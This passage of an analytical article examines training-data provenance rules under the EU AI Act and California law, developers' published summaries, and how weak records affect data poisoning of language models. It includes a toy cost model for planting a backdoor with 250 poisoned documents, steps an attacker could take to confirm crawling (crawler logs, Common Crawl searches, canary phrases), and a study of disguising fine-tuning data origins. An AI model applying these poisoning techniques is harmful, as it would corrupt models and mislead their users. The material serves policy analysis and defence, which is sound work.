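Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers give the total amount of data only in very broad ranges and need not reveal the mix of sources. The advocacy group Open Future criticises these ranges in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* because they replace precise figures on size, composition and provenance. The form also doesn't cover text that a model reads while in use, such as a planted page that a chatbot fetches for an answer, unless the model learns from it.

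The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

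Other parts of the Act deal with data origin and poisoning more directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage how they collect data and where it comes from. Article 15 requires those systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. For general-purpose models, Annex XI requires developers to document the data's provenance and their methods for detecting unsuitable sources. They must show this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it.

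### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but names no dataset, owner or website. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were both similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

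Developers were slow to publish the European summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five by 12 January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Apertus, an open Swiss language model, received top grades, and only Microsoft's Phi failed. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they argue that if small open-source teams can fill in the form, wealthy companies can too. Large companies may have more to disclose and more lawsuits to fear, but neither makes them unable to fill it in.

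The prospect of enforcement prompted more developers to publish summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 but dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39 summaries. The lab, where two of the January assessors work, mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its dated releases they had used, so an outsider could not look up which pages were in the data.

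OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September. Common Crawl is the only large public dataset it names. The form requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI gives kinds of site instead, such as "legal and government resources". The summary dates the start of collection for crawled pages to around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's California disclosure gives a start date of about 2018. The earlier date may refer to old pages in someone else's archive, but the form has a separate section for those.

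The answers about user data are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the AI model, but "yes" for interactions with its other services, and gave ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, as examples. These answers leave it unclear whether users could have poisoned the model through their conversations. The summary also names three OpenAI models that generated synthetic data, but says that unnamed internal and third-party models did so too. The missing names matter for security because a model trained on another model's output can pick up a hidden preference from it.

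### What developers gain from weak records

Data without a good record is cheap and plentiful. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, they found more than 70 per cent of licences missing and error rates above 50 per cent. A developer who accepted only datasets displaying a correct licence would have had to exclude most of them or trace each licence by hand, as the auditors did. The audit did not look for poisoned data, but a licence is one of the easiest facts to copy along with a dataset, so sites that lose it have probably lost much of the rest of the dataset's history.

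Missing licences save a developer money at first but create a legal risk, because the developer may unknowingly use data whose author forbade commercial use. Secrecy reduces that risk by making it harder for the author to find out about the use. Blankvoort and colleagues write that developers used to disclose more about their data, and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the European summaries.

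A court can still demand the information, but may not get a reliable answer. Meta, the defendant in a copyright case, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding part of its record, never kept a complete one, or is telling the truth.

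Companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the least disclosed subjects. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added criteria and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep good internal records.

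### Disguising where fine-tuning data came from

A dishonest developer might go further and hide the origin of data they had no right to use. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this would work by simulating such a developer. In its main example, the developer fine-tunes a model on 7,000 conversations between patients and doctors, taken without permission from an online clinic, and then claims to have used only conversations generated by ChatGPT.

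They tried three ways to make this lie harder to expose. The developer can use only part of the clinic's data, so the clinic does not know which conversations to test for. He can have a model paraphrase every conversation. Or he can train a teacher model on the real conversations and use the invented ones to pass its knowledge to the model he releases.

The clinic would usually turn to a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. A lower score should mean that it was. After paraphrasing, the clinic's conversations averaged 0.411 and the ones invented by ChatGPT averaged 0.115, so the test pointed to the wrong dataset. The test was also wrong with the other disguises, so paraphrasing alone doesn't explain the error. Huang and colleagues explain that ChatGPT's conversations are simpler, which makes them easy for a model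 to predict even if it never trained on them. Much of the deception therefore came from using such predictable text as the decoy.

Their own audit compares a large sample of the model's output with the clinic's data, in meaning and word choice. In tests on medical and legal data, it worked despite paraphrasing and distillation. They argue that a developer who removed every trace would also lose the expertise he took the data for. Some traces look easy to remove, though. One of the most distinctive words that survived all three disguises was "ChatDoctor", which a careful developer could delete with a simple search.

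The study shows that developers could disguise their sources, but it doesn't measure how many do. A contractor could also use the method against a developer, by paraphrasing stolen or poisoned data and selling it as original work. Like the clinic, the developer would then be trying to work out the text's origin from the text alone.

### What the developer knows and what the public knows

"Weak provenance" can mean that the developer has no record of where the data came from, or that the public cannot see such a record. The two problems often occur together, but each can occur without the other.

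| | The public knows | The public does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows | Apertus: its makers documented the training data openly | GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI filtered its data by domain but does not list the domains |
| The developer does not know | LAION-5B: outsiders searched the published list and found links to illegal images that LAION had missed | LAION-400M: 175 million pictures had changed, and nobody had kept the originals |

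The benefits of secrecy depend on what the public knows, so a developer could keep a signed manifest of every file and publish nothing. xAI's trade-secret argument is a reason to withhold a list of sources from competitors, but not a reason for xAI to lack one. The transparency index also measures what the public knows, whereas the audit of dataset licences found gaps that affect developers too.

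Developers gain less from weak provenance than attackers do. They save the cost of keeping records, and they may gain some legal protection, because a detailed record could become evidence against them and a court cannot order a company to hand over a record it never made. This gives companies a reason to know less about their own data, even if knowing more would make their models safer.

Weak provenance helps attackers most directly when the developer cannot tell which site or supplier a poisoned document came from. The developer then cannot find other documents from that source, refuse new ones, or retrain without its data. The attacker can try again under the same name, because nobody has connected that name with the first attempt.

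### A toy model of the attacker's costs

A simple calculation shows how both kinds of knowledge affect the price of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs $n$ poisoned documents in a training set, pays $c$ to place each one on the web, and has a probability $q$ that the developer collects and keeps it. To get $n$ documents in, he has to place about $n/q$, so

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{nc}{q}.$$

The probability $q$ is $s$ times $f$, where $s$ is the chance that the attacker places a document where the developer collects data, and $f$ is the chance that the document then passes the developer's source filter. Secrecy lowers $s$ because the attacker has to guess where to place documents. Good internal records lower $f$ because the developer can reject unknown or discredited sources. The table uses 250 documents, which was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in experiments. The price of one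 dollar per document and all the probabilities are illustrative.

| Public knows the sources? | Developer filters by source? | $s$ | $f$ | $q$ | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | $250 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | $2,500 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $2,500 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | $25,000 |

Secrecy and filtering have equal effects here only because the illustrative probabilities are equal. Unlike secrecy, filtering by source can also raise $c$. If a new domain costs $10 and the developer blocks each one after ten documents, the attacker pays an extra dollar per document, which doubles the cost of the attack.

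The formula assumes that the developer collects each document independently. If the attacker puts all 250 on one website, the developer will probably take all of them or none. With $q=0.01$, the attacker then pays $250 for a 1 per cent chance of success. If he repeats this on 100 websites, for $25,000, his chance of succeeding at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. That figure holds only if the attempts are independent. A developer who recognised that the same person ran the first two websites could block the other 98.

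A hundredfold increase in effort would deter a prankster, but not an organisation that already publishes on a large scale. At the odds in the last row, an attacker would have to place 25,000 documents. The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, which is more than 25,000 every three days.

The price of one dollar may also be too high. The false articles about vaccines cost a quarter of a cent each to generate. At that price, the attack in the last row would cost $62.50, not counting the cost of getting the articles onto the web. But $q$ can also be much lower than 0.01. It is an estimated 0.13 per cent for comments planted on random pages, so getting 250 of them into the training set would cost about $190,000 at a dollar per planted comment, or $480 at a quarter of a cent.

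### How an attacker gets around secrecy

An attacker can use a published list of image addresses to identify exactly which domains to buy. Without a list, he can still find out whether his own pages have been copied. OpenAI publishes the identifiers and internet addresses of its crawler, GPTBot, which helps website owners recognise and block it. An attacker can use the same information to find GPTBot's visits in his server log and see which pages it copied. Common Crawl's archive is public, so he can also search it for his pages, as DFRLab did for the Pravda network's.

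Neither check shows whether a page passed the developer's filters. To find out, an attacker could put a different invented phrase on each of his websites, wait for the developer's next model and test which phrases it can complete. This would take months, and the model might not memorise a phrase that appeared only once in the training data. A patient attacker could repeat each phrase on many pages of its site, then keep using the sites whose phrases the model completed.

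The European Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that is not listed in their training-data summary. An attacker owns the rights to the pages he writes, so he could ask about his own website to find out whether a developer used its content. A developer could limit this by answering only after a delay, or only for established publishers, but small publishers would then find it harder to learn what happened to their work.

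Secrecy is more effective when few people can supply data. An attacker cannot find a private collection of medical records in a server log, and he may not know which contractor writes a company's fine-tuning examples. But secrecy no longer protects the developer if the attacker works for the contractor. The developer would then need an internal record of who wrote each example.

### Whether disclosure would help attackers or defenders more

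Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking training data for poison. Outsiders could search LAION's published list, but DFRLab could not see how many of the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl were kept by the large developers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's court brief in support of California, argues that developers control access to information about how they build their systems.

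Suppose that, in the toy model, publishing the sources raises $s$ from 0.1 to 1, but outsiders find and report nine tenths of the poisoned documents before the next training run. The attack then costs as much as it did under secrecy. If outsiders found only half, publication would make the attack five times cheaper. Nobody has measured the rise in $s$ or the share of poison outsiders find for a real dataset. LAION's experience suggests that outsiders can find material that clearly does not belong, but poison that reads like ordinary prose would be much harder to spot.

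A summary may also be too coarse to help an attacker, who could probably guess that OpenAI uses Common Crawl and can't learn where to post from a phrase such as "community and general-interest sites". This weakens any security argument against OpenAI's published summaries. It also weakens the argument that they improve security, because no one can use them to check for the domains of a known propaganda network. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (January 2026) makes this complaint more generally, describing a "specification gap" between the goals of disclosure rules and the information that developers must publish.

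A summary that followed the European form in full would be more useful to both sides. A developer who had crawled 30 million domains would list the top 10 per cent by content, or three million names. Attackers and defenders could both search the list for lapsed domains, attackers to buy them and defenders to exclude them. The attacker would have to aim at a later model, since developers publish the summary when a model goes on the market, after most of its training. The list would omit the other 27 million domains. A new website with 250 poisoned pages would almost certainly be among them, so outsiders who relied on the list would miss it.

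An inspector could search the complete record without publishing it. The documentation that Annex XI requires could give the AI Office a starting point, although a general account of data provenance need not name every domain. Before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office was expected to deal with safety and security first. At the end of August, the office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documents on their internal security practices, including how they test models for cybersecurity risks (Mondaq, *AI Round Up August 2026*, 2026). An inspection could reveal a poisoned source only if the developer had recorded where the data came from.
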